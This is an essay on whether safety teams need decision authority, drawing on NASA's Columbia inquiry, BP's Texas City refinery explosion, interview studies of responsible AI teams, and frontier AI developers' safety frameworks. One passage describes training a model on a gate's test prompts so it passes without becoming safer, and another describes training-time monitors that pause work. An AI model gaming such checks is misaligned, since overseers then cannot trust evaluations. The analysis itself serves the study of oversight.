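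Authority probably doesn't explain all of that very large difference. A company that takes safety seriously is more likely both to promote its safety adviser and to buy good scaffolding. Borys takes "management authority" to mean how high up the adviser reports, but to do so he has to presume that the advice-only staff reported lower down. Elsewhere in the same review, he says there is no strong evidence that reporting lines are important. Another study, of 62 American hospitals, found that safety professionals had no effect on injury rates.

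A Dutch evaluation of 17 safety projects across 29 companies suggests that energy matters as well as rank. In the successful projects, top managers and, above all, the safety professional coordinating the work showed more effort and creativity. Companies where neither drove the change were five times more likely to fail. Since the study looked at many factors at once, it can't show how much a coordinator could have achieved without a top manager's support.

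### A condition for adoption

A simple condition shows why the same safety team may succeed with one standard and fail with another. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its terms. A team adopts a standard when

C ≤ B + V + p × K

where C is the cost of adopting the standard, B is the team's own benefit from it, V is the cost of being seen not to comply, p is the chance that the dispute reaches someone with the power to act, and K is the consequence if it does. All except p can be measured in days, meaning the number of days of delay that the product head would accept to gain the benefit or avoid the consequence.

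Suppose the misuse test takes two days. The product head thinks that catching problems before launch is worth one day to her, and that avoiding a bad rating in the quarterly report is worth a quarter of a day. She puts the chance of serious escalation at 5% and its consequence at five days, which adds another quarter of a day. The total is 1.5 days, so she skips the test.

Now suppose she does run it, and the model gives nine dangerous answers when the limit is four. The standard requires her to fix the model before launch, which will take fifteen working days, but the right-hand side is still only 1.5. The table shows how individual changes by the company affect both standards, with one row combining two changes.

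| Change | Term that changes | Total in days | Two-day test | Three-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 + 0.25 + 5% × 5 = 1.5 | Skipped | Refused |
| Better arguments | B rises to 2 | 2 + 0.25 + 5% × 5 = 2.5 | Adopted | Refused |
| Comply-or-explain rule | V rises to 2 | 1 + 2 + 5% × 5 = 3.25 | Adopted | Refused |
| Escalation right, or a reporting line to the top | p rises to 50% | 1 + 0.25 + 50% × 5 = 3.75 | Adopted | Refused |
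| Sponsor who acts on objections | K rises to 20 | 1 + 0.25 + 5% × 20 = 2.25 | Adopted | Refused |
| Escalation right and sponsor together | p rises to 50%, K to 20 | 1 + 0.25 + 50% × 20 = 11.25 | Adopted | Refused |
| Law with occasional inspections | p rises to 10%, K to 80 | 1 + 0.25 + 10% × 80 = 9.25 | Adopted | Refused |
| Release gate that the safety team controls | p rises to 100%, K to 60 | 1 + 0.25 + 100% × 60 = 61.25 | Adopted | Accepted |

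Almost any approach would get the two-day test adopted. The safety team could even leave the right-hand side unchanged and reduce C to about half a day with a script that finishes overnight. This is why guidance, focal points and scorecards can achieve a good deal without authority.

None of these changes comes close to persuading the product head to accept a delay of three weeks (fifteen working days). To accept it for the benefit alone, she would have to value that benefit at more than fourteen times what she does now, and a better presentation is unlikely to change her view that much.

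On its own, the escalation right adds 2.25 days and the sponsor adds 0.75, but together they add 9.75 because the condition multiplies p by K. Either is of little use without the other, since a safety team needs both a way to bring disputes to an executive and an executive who will act on them.

A gate can work even if it doesn't always hold. In this example, the product head would wait up to sixty days to avoid losing the launch, so a 23% chance that the gate holds is enough to make her accept the delay. She would still do better to fix the model if the chief executive overruled the safety team three times out of four.

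The condition doesn't test whether the standard deserves to be adopted. If nine dangerous answers in 400 would do little harm, a three-week delay might be a bad decision, and a safety team with a gate could impose it anyway. The product head's refusal would then be useful information about the standard. The condition also treats its terms as independent, though they probably aren't. If a safety team escalates every dispute, product heads may stop listening to its arguments, which would lower B.

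### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

The best-documented case for independent authority comes from NASA. In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

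NASA had received similar advice before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission found that the agency's safety system had been "silent". It recommended a central safety office that would report to the head of the agency and have "direct authority" over safety throughout NASA. NASA set up the office but didn't give it that authority. Each human space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

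By 2003 the central office appeared to have the power to block a launch, because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. The board explained why that signature meant so little.

Much of the problem was money. The shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres, so its budget determined how much safety work it got, and the people who were supposed to check the programme depended on it for their jobs. The board thought cost and schedule pressures could easily influence the safety staff's judgement without anyone intending it.

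Safety responsibilities also overlapped. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process. He organised the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme's manager on safety, so he was expected to assess his own work independently.

The safety staff couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they could either approve the programme's engineering work without really checking it or argue in a committee where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". A formal right to refuse is hard to use in that position, because the person refusing has to explain why.

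NASA had meanwhile granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 items on the shuttle's critical items list whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill its crew. It granted a waiver when it couldn't redesign or replace a component, so a waiver wasn't necessarily careless. But more than 36% of the waivers, over 1,160, had gone ten years without review. Explanations under a comply-or-explain rule could easily go unreviewed too. An explanation that was reasonable when written may no longer be true, and a team has little reason to reopen it.

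The board also found that engineers were not required to use NASA's database of lessons from past problems and did so only occasionally. Having good information available helped them no more than written guidance had helped the software developers and clinicians.

### Who owns the requirements

For comparison, the board looked at two safety programmes in the US Navy, one for nuclear reactors and another, SUBSAFE, for preventing submarines from flooding. In both, the people who set technical requirements and decide whether to allow exceptions are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. A SUBSAFE manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from both the organisation with final technical authority and the one that verifies compliance.

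The reactor programme made safety the responsibility of the engineers who own the requirements, which goes further than adding an independent safety office to watch over a programme. The people with the authority therefore also had the knowledge to use it. That knowledge could build up over time because the director serves for at least eight years and the programme records the reason for every technical requirement.

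The board's other example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that checks Air Force rockets from the design stage on and then states in a letter whether each one is ready to launch. The board reported a failure probability of 2.9% for launches checked this way, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. But the board chose all three programmes because they had done well, so the comparison leaves out any organisations that gave engineers the same authority and still had accidents. Air Force and commercial launches probably also differed in their budgets, their rockets and how much the customer was willing to spend on checking. The comparison makes a good case that independent authority is compatible with getting dangerous work done, but it is weaker evidence of how much of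 the safety came from that authority rather than from money, training or a patient customer.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Warwick, an aviation journalist, reported that it would be responsible for all technical requirements and waivers. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, gave the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

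According to the news site btw.media, NASA created independent engineering capacity, changed how the team managing each mission worked, and flew again in July 2005. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. Discovery then shed a large piece of foam from a different part of its tank, and NASA paused flights to redesign the tank again.

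It is hard to tell from this how well the new arrangement worked. Engineers free of schedule pressure can still misjudge a tank, so the foam doesn't show that independence failed. The decision to stop doesn't show that it succeeded either, because two years after losing a crew to foam, NASA's managers would probably have stopped no matter who owned the requirements. A better test would be whether the engineers could still delay a launch ten years after an accident, when most people had stopped worrying about another one.

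### Hopkins and the separate line to the top

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian researcher who studies industrial disasters, reached a similar conclusion from the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed fifteen workers in 2005. Engineers Ireland's *A system designed for disaster* explains that BP treated its sites as separate businesses, each responsible for meeting its own commercial targets and complying with regulations. The corporate centre exercised little oversight, and most of it was about cutting costs. BP had centralised control of financial performance but left the sites to manage the risk of fires and explosions.

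Hopkins argues that if specialists report to a site manager, who reports to a regional manager and so on, everyone who passes on a warning also has a budget to meet and can decide that the warning isn't important enough to repeat. Suppose four managers stand between a specialist and the chief executive, and each passes on a given warning 70% of the time. The warning then reaches the chief executive only 24% of the time. Hopkins therefore wants technical specialists to have their own centralised reporting line, independent of the commercial one, so that they can quickly take a decision to the chief executive. This raises p in the adoption condition.

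Monteiro, Hopkins and Melo developed the argument with a case study of an oil and gas company. They describe three situations in which they think its decentralised structure contributed to a bad outcome, and call for a more centralised safety structure with greater independence from business pressures. Three bad outcomes can show how decentralisation does damage but not how often, because the same structure was presumably in place when nothing went wrong.

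Hopkins drew his argument largely from disasters. For her Australian National University thesis, *The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, Balu asked thirty professionals from nine companies in the Australian resources sector whether they recognised it in their ordinary work, and wrote a case study of each company. She found that safety professionals and technical experts typically couldn't fulfil their responsibilities within their official roles, so they challenged the limits of those roles or worked around them.

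This supports Hopkins's main concern, that an organisation's design affects whether safety-critical details reach the people who need them. But Balu added that support from leaders, management systems and personal credibility could also raise or lower a specialist's influence. Leaders seem especially important, because a chief executive can change the structure as well as set the company's priorities. The usefulness of a separate reporting line therefore depends on who receives the reports.

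Balu also noticed that people widely expected safety specialists to be personally persuasive. She takes this as a sign that companies accept that specialists will have little delegated authority. If she is right, training specialists to be more persuasive could make matters worse in one respect, because helping them cope with a badly designed job would give their employers less reason to redesign it.

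The thesis tests Hopkins's view only in a limited way. It measures influence as the specialists perceived it, and they have an obvious interest in the idea that they deserve more. It doesn't compare accident rates between companies with different structures. The thesis is still useful because it shows that people in nine companies described the problem without a disaster to prompt them.

### What authority can damage

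Safety professionals are wary of using authority. Those interviewed in a 2018 study by Provan, Dekker and Rae could cite legal obligations and company policy to make a line manager comply, but they believed that this damaged the relationship and would reduce their influence in the long run.

The same professionals felt a moral duty to decide what was safe, but they also insisted that safety was entirely the responsibility of line managers. These views are hard to reconcile. If a specialist decides that a job is safe, the manager can reasonably think he has done his part by asking her, and he may stop looking for problems himself.

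Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, argue more broadly against what they call centralised control, in which specialists decide what is safe and press everyone else to conform. They collect complaints from thirty years of safety research. One is that audits and investigations set specialists against the people they check. Another is that a focus on conformity makes people less open, so the organisation learns less. Specialists are also said to monopolise safety decisions and push aside others who know the work better, and their rulings to become yes-or-no answers that nobody revises when new information arrives.

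Responsibility can also move downwards. Many companies tell every worker that she may stop a job she thinks is unsafe. According to Provan and colleagues, this shifts the duty to spot danger from managers to the front line and leaves the worker to deal with the conflict that stopping causes. A junior employee may see the right to stop work mainly as something she can be blamed for not using, rather than as a power. Focal points run the same risk of being blamed.

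Their alternative is "guided adaptability". No plan fits every situation, so people will always depart from plans, and specialists should help them do it safely. To do this, specialists spend time with the people who do the work, find out where they are under strain, and get them what they need.

The evidence for this is uneven. The 2020 paper reviews other people's research and has no new data. Many of the problems it lists also come from paperwork and reporting, which an advisory team can impose on people even if it has no power to stop them. Authority also doesn't have to spoil relationships. The health physicists Huising studied had as much authority as the biosafety officers, but researchers never complained to managers about the physicists.

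The worry about hidden problems is harder to answer, because it follows from the same arithmetic that makes a gate attractive. Suppose the safety team controls the gate and the product head faces a three-week delay. Her engineers could instead spend three days training the model on the 400 test prompts, so that it passes without becoming any safer. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that specialists will notice, and that the consequence would be as bad for her as a forty-day delay, the expected loss from cheating is 3 + 20% × 40 = 11 days. That is less than the fifteen working days she would otherwise lose, so a product head with few scruples would cheat.

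Without the gate, she would have had no reason to cheat. She would have launched anyway, but the safety team would at least have known that the model gave nine dangerous answers. The gate stops the launch only if the safety team can detect cheating. In this example, the chance of detection has to exceed 30% before honesty becomes her better option. Keeping some prompts secret and having specialists run them would probably be enough. NASA's safety staff lacked this kind of independent analysis.

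### Which decisions to take out of the team's hands

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Provan and colleagues say that guided adaptability builds on central control rather than replacing it. They start from a framework that Woods, one of those colleagues, wrote after the Columbia accident. Woods thought a safety organisation should be involved in everyday decisions, informed about how people really work, informative to others, and independent. He listed owning technical standards among its tasks, which is close to what the accident board wanted.

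The remaining disagreement is mostly about which decisions specialists should control. Provan and colleagues are writing about frequent adjustments to daily work, where the people on the spot usually know more than a central office does. The accident board was concerned with rare decisions to accept a known danger, where the person deciding is under pressure to meet a deadline. An organisation can give specialists authority over these rare decisions without giving them authority over daily adjustments.

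At the AI company, daily changes to the homework tutor's filters would therefore not need a signature. Forty teams would generate far more requests than the six specialists could read, and they would soon be approving them without looking. Exceeding the threshold for dangerous answers should require a signature, because teams do it only occasionally, the burden of meeting the threshold can be far greater than a product head will accept voluntarily, and she should not decide whether to waive it for her own launch.

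Even here, the safety team doesn't necessarily need a veto. The chief executive could announce that only she may waive the threshold, so every launch over the limit goes to her automatically. That raises p in the adoption condition to 100%. If the product head would accept twenty days' delay to avoid defending nine dangerous answers in front of the chief executive, the total is 21.25 days, and the product head fixes the model. If three of the twenty teams that release something each quarter exceed the limit, the chief executive has to hear three cases, which is manageable, unlike forty disputes a month.

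NASA's experience suggests a few conditions for making this work. The safety team's funding shouldn't come from the products it checks, and its specialists need enough time and computing power to test a model themselves. The product head should have to show that the model is ready. Before the Challenger accident, NASA did the reverse and made a contractor prove that it was unsafe to launch. Each waiver should cover one release and then expire, so that nobody inherits several thousand old waivers.

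The best time to ask for this authority is when no launch is at stake. Product heads don't yet know whose model will fail, so most of them would probably agree that somebody else should decide what happens to it. If a model fails in launch week, the head responsible for it will have strong views about the rule, and may also bring in most of the company's revenue.

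## What happened to responsible AI teams in technology companies

Technology companies have already run advisory teams much like the six people in the example. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most companies began to take an active interest in responsible AI in 2018. They hired specialists in fairness, ethics or responsible AI to find and reduce harms from their products, such as a model that works worse for one ethnic group than for another. Their work differed from testing frontier models for severe risks, but they had the same problem of getting product teams to listen.

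*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* gives the fullest account of these teams' daily work. In 2022 Ali, Christin and colleagues spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They also interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning but not on ethics. They included these four to learn how other staff saw the ethics specialists.

Product teams were mostly friendly. One interviewee, who had held ethics roles at several companies, said everyone told her they were happy to help. But the specialists had little money or authority of their own, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back the engineer's team if it got in the way of a launch.

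One of the four outsiders, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and pointed out, correctly, that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised its algorithms for racial bias several times. The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This check was tiny and informal, but it suggests that some of these teams were almost unknown to the people they were supposed to advise.

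### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

Ali and colleagues identified three barriers. The first was that launches came before everything else. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Hardly anyone disputed the specialists' advice, but product teams said they had to launch. They also tended to ask for advice late, often after they had trained the model, when a serious change would mean missing the date.

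The second barrier was that ethics is hard to measure, while companies rewarded people for improving a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose more money than slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems weren't built to produce it, so the product stayed as it was. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had also put the burden of proof on the people raising safety concerns.

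Some engineers were willing to meet a standard but couldn't find out what it was. When specialists recommended tools that show how well a model works for different demographic groups, engineers asked what threshold they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The specialists often had no answer, because neither the law nor their own field had set one. Their hesitation is understandable, because a model might help everyone but help some groups much more, and setting a threshold means deciding how much of that difference is acceptable.

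Even so, a provisional number would probably have helped the specialists more than none. Several interviewees hoped regulation would eventually supply clear standards, but others worried that uniform rules would fit some products badly.

Frequent reorganisations were the third barrier. The intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. Specialists who relied on personal relationships lost them when teams moved. If a company reorganised twice a year and each reorganisation broke a third of a specialist's working relationships, a specialist who started the year with one contact in each of forty teams would have about eighteen left at the end.

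### What got product teams to cooperate

The specialists had the most success when product teams consulted them during design, because their suggestions could still change the direction of the work. Several thought that leaders should require early review.

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) reports an objection to involving responsible AI specialists from the start of every project. Someone at a large financial company said that thousands of teams there were working on models at any one time and about 80% of the models never reached users, so the specialists would waste most of their time. A reasonable compromise is to require a review when a team decides to turn an experiment into a product. By then the team knows the model matters, but it may not yet have promised anyone a release date.

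Allies helped too. One specialist in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person came when he presented his results. Others automated their tests to make them easy to use. Another specialist learned each team's jargon, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", and offered to help build a better product.

These methods worked only with some teams. Specialists worked closely with people who cared about the subject and sometimes stopped working with teams that were indifferent or annoyed. Some product teams acknowledged a criticism but said they wouldn't act on it. Others tried to hand all the work to the ethics staff, even though only the product team understood the model well enough to do it. As a result, the scrutiny a product received depended on who ran it rather than on how much harm it could do.

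A few interviewees described a more regular process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee had to review and approve any product the assessment classed as a "sensitive use". This process treats product teams the same whether or not they are friendly to the responsible AI team. Interviewees usually liked it, but only a small minority worked at companies that had it.

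### The personal risk of objecting

Where no process calls for an objection, the person who raises one can look like a troublemaker. One interviewee said that loudly asking for more brakes had been risky for this reason. Another, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a problem around the time of a launch and effectively have to become a whistleblower without protection. He said the people who have to tell a team to cancel a launch are often too junior to make that decision.

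According to Ali and colleagues, people from marginalised groups often carried more of this risk. Some felt a stronger duty to speak up because they had experienced discrimination. One woman of colour said some of the hostility she met reminded her of racist and misogynist internet forums, and that she still had to answer it diplomatically. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

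The interviews can't show how often companies punish people who object. But the fear of punishment can keep staff quiet even if it is exaggerated, and most of them had seen news coverage of Gebru losing her job. An escalation right would help with this fear even if the specialist lost the dispute, because reporting a failed test to a senior manager would be a required part of her job.

### From measuring a problem to fixing it

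*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) mainly examines whether responsible AI teams' work changed the products companies released. It considers this separately from whether the teams had made their practices routine. Between February and July 2023, the researchers interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies. All the interviewees were based in the United States and had done hands-on AI ethics work within the previous three years.

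The teams were fairly good at making practices routine. They would build a fairness measure for one product, test it there, and then turn it into a tool that others could use. The most successful teams built such measures into the software that engineers use to compare two versions of a product, so the fairness results appeared automatically next to the business results. Release reviews were often optional at first, and specialists had to chase product teams to take part. Once leaders made the reviews compulsory, reviewers could insist on essential changes before a release and schedule the rest for later.

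Changing products was much harder. One interviewee said of a fairness measure in the comparison software that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". An applied scientist joined an important project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

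A product team can measure a problem without giving up much, but fixing it may mean dropping a feature or missing a deadline. In one dispute over a generative AI product, specialists wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system but kept the disputed function, which it considered a selling point. Other teams chose quick fixes. Before some public demonstrations, one company added a list of blocked terms that broke several of its other systems.

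Product teams could also make measurement difficult. One team gave specialists no way to test the product as users would experience it, so the specialists had to write programs to collect its output from outside.

Not all of these specialists wanted a veto. Many told Ahlawat and colleagues that their job was to provide good information and that they lacked the knowledge to weigh it against everything else a product needs. One was frustrated to see teams compromise on ethics for speed, yet still thought product managers should make the final decision.

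People who audit algorithms have had similar trouble. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. In the survey, 80% of auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented, a figure that Ali and colleagues quote. The 80% may describe fewer than 152 people, because the survey also went to people who don't audit algorithms but whose work is directly relevant to audits.

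If companies ignored one recommendation in ten at random, about 80% of auditors who had each made fifteen recommendations would have had at least one ignored. The figure could also be 80% if those auditors' clients had ignored nearly everything they recommended. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to count ignored recommendations instead of auditors.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that ethics teams inside companies keep a similar count, recording how often a measure crosses its threshold and the company approves the change anyway. In the example company, that would be the number of launches that went ahead with more than four dangerous answers. A vice-president would learn more from that number than from the share of teams that ran the test.

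### What made companies invest

The specialists in *Minimum Viable Ethics* relied on three arguments when they wanted a product team to change something.

| Argument | Why it worked | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires this, or soon will | Fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation are easy to imagine | Harms that no current or expected law covers |
| This will make the product better | It helps the team reach its own targets | Harms to small groups of users, and fixes that reduce use of the product |
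| This will end a crisis | Leaders want a quick solution and give specialists more freedom | Problems that have not yet become public |

The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. But the argument also changed the teams' work. A specialist who had worked on making AI systems easier to understand saw the team move to legal compliance, and felt it now served the company instead of the people who would use its products.

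Responsible AI teams briefly had unusual power during crises such as elections and periods of unrest, when product teams were more willing to accept changes. One engineer's emergency method for sorting sensitive content later grew into a broader project. Some specialists working on generative AI said their companies had known about problems that dominated the news after a release, and had decided not to fix them first.

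A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a problem fixed if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would seriously damage the product's results.

Wang and colleagues asked what had persuaded companies to give responsible AI more money and attention. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in fields that included technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Ten of the interviewees were scientists or engineers, two worked on products, and four were managers or executives.

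All 16 mentioned the fear of bad press; good press mattered much less. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, because it shows that even a company that thinks it is in control can get into trouble. The fear could also backfire. One company working on responsible AI avoided saying so, or doing anything visible, in case somebody criticised the attempt.

Nearly all the participants mentioned the law. It sometimes hindered their work because rules against collecting or using data on attributes such as race can stop a company from measuring whether its product treats racial groups differently. One participant worried that uniform requirements would lead people to do things that made no sense for their product.

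Specialists found practical ways to ask product teams for less. One participant negotiated a delay of a fixed number of weeks, during which the product team had to show that it was working on the problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. However, they did not have to fix the problem, so they could still release a model with the same fault.

### What made them cut back

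Support for responsible AI teams often depended on how well the business was doing. Five of Wang and colleagues' participants said there was more money for responsible AI work in good times, and three described hiring pauses in bad times. Ahlawat and colleagues saw the same pattern among their own interviewees. Companies laid off several of them, some before the study began and some after their interviews. One interviewee said that such teams' work "can be wiped out overnight".

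At one company, a senior full-time specialist in AI ethics lost their job, and a colleague informally took on part of the work as a volunteer. A volunteer has less time for the work than a full-time specialist and lacks the senior position that helps in arguments with a product team, though outsiders might have thought the work was continuing.

The employees interviewed mostly attributed the cuts to economic pressure and the view that ethics work was optional. Managers might say that product teams should handle the work themselves. That is a good reason if the product teams get the time, skills and duties the specialists had, but it can also be a convenient excuse. An outsider could check a year later whether the product teams got them.

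Cuts to responsible AI teams at some companies may have helped specialists elsewhere. Seven of Wang and colleagues' participants said that publicity about companies mistreating or eliminating these teams gave other companies a reason to set themselves apart. One of the seven said that a smaller company could compete more easily on responsibility than on generative AI, where its rivals had far more resources. Another participant was more skeptical, saying that a company doesn't have to do much to claim it is responsible because nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough.

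### Changes since 2023

All of these interviews are at least three years old, and the work has since become more formal. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, responsible AI usually depended on individuals acting on their own initiative. Some developers discovered biases by accident or started testing for them after a chat with a colleague. Studies published since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and standard documentation. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

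This updates *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, which found that much depended on individual effort. Part of the change could come from researchers interviewing different people, since later studies are more likely to include specialists once companies have created jobs for them. One study in the review avoids this problem because its author interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the field had come to treat AI ethics as more important, but this is evidence about attitudes, which were already favorable in 2022.

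The review also confirms some older complaints, finding that staff still lack training and get uneven support from their organisations. A few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, likewise concluded that companies don't sufficiently apply ethical guidelines in daily work. They interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, about half of whom worked in general software development, so their study provides little evidence about dedicated ethics teams.

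More jobs and procedures don't necessarily mean less harm. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. The review is therefore good evidence that companies do more responsible AI work than they used to, but weak evidence about what this work achieves. Five of its nine authors were at Microsoft Research, part of a company that sells AI products, though they report many problems.

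### Who agreed to talk

The people in these studies may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and four of those who agreed wouldn't allow a recording. This could bias the findings in either direction, because frustrated people may have been keener to talk, but people with the most serious complaints also had the most to lose by talking.

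Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had recently left the work, because teams were unstable and turnover was high. This was sensible, since a study of only current employees would have missed every team that had closed. But it may also have given them more accounts of bad outcomes than a typical team would provide.

Wang and colleagues probably had the opposite bias. They looked for people who understood or controlled how a company set its priorities and asked about successes. Two of the three authors also worked for a responsible AI company, which has an interest in showing that other companies can be persuaded to invest. Yet their participants also described launch pressure, dependence on individuals and the need to present ethics as good for the product. These findings are more believable because they appeared in samples with different likely biases.

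The two 2024 studies aren't fully independent, however. Both had authors at Princeton and recruited participants from the same small field within a few months of each other, and one *Minimum Viable Ethics* author commented on a draft of the other paper. The participants are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether some took part in both studies.

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by sampling launches instead of people. With access to one company's records, they could choose fifty launches at random, list what the specialists had recommended for each, and check what the product team did. The sample would include launches that went smoothly and those where nobody asked the specialists.

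## Who advises and who decides at frontier AI developers

Few of the responsible AI specialists in those studies had written rules about who could stop a launch. The companies that train the most capable AI models now publish such rules in safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a framework.

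A framework shows who has the formal right to decide, but not who argued for what in a particular case. Companies publish very little about those arguments, so outsiders infer much of what they believe about these decisions.

### Roles in the frameworks

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company, has only an advisory role. According to OpenAI's April 2025 post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

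The committee has more power. Peters reported in 2024 that it has the authority to delay model launches over safety concerns. But the company's leaders brief it on safety evaluations, so it gets much of its information from the people whose decisions it is supposed to check.

In the first version of the framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI assigned research, evaluations and monitoring to a Preparedness team that reported to the Safety Advisory Group. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) says that OpenAI dissolved this team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups. This source is a machine-written summary of a news article, so it is weak evidence of why OpenAI did this or what effect it had. The other groups may handle the duties well, but outsiders can no longer look to one team for them.

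At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the company's chief operating officer and a vice-president for responsibility as co-chairs. A separate forum, Launch Review, approves model releases, according to Google (2026). The company also has an AGI Futures Council, on which Google's senior managers sit with directors of its parent company, Alphabet.

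Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports that assess the danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. In some cases, its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. The trust, a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company, appoints some of the directors.

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has a section on governance. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as significantly more rigorous. Meta's row in the table comes from version 1.1 of the old framework, which divided the work into planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding.

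| Developer | Advice and review | Decision | Check on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board committee, which can delay a launch |
| Anthropic | Risk Reports | The company | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in special cases |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Launch Review forum | Senior managers and Alphabet directors meet in a separate council |
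| Meta (version 1.1) | Teams that evaluate and mitigate risks | Senior decision-makers | Findings at any stage can go to a central review |

All four give the decision to the company's own people. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new governance section in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) thin and criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Internal decisions can still be careful, but to tell whether safety specialists can stop a release at Google, an outsider needs to know who sits on the Launch Review forum and whether one member can block a release that the others support.

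### Firm rules and flexible judgements

The frameworks do contain rules that look like release gates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to meet new legal requirements, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further safeguards bring the risk down. The older *Preparedness Framework* goes further by requiring sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reaches its top threshold, "Critical", even if the company never plans to release the model.

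OpenAI's leadership still has to judge what is acceptable or sufficient. It is as if the AI company with forty teams banned any launch that exceeded the limit for dangerous answers but let the chief executive decide what counted as dangerous. The safety team would need the chief executive's agreement to enforce the rule, as would the product head to get around it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. Without one, a company could call a safeguard sufficient whether it stops 90% of attacks or 99.9%. Out of 10,000 attempts, the first would let 1,000 through and the second would let ten through.

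OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice leaves less room for argument and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

OpenAI has also given its specialists the power to stop work, though not to stop a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch models during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, which have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If the teams can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

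This is full enforcement power, because nobody has to persuade a product head or find a vice-president. A company can probably grant it more easily than a veto over launches, since a stopped training run can restart the next day and no customer has been promised anything. The post doesn't say whose view prevails if the research team thinks the alarm is false and the safety team isn't sure. Its wording suggests that the activity should stop, since a divided group hasn't conclusively determined anything.

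### What leadership can rewrite

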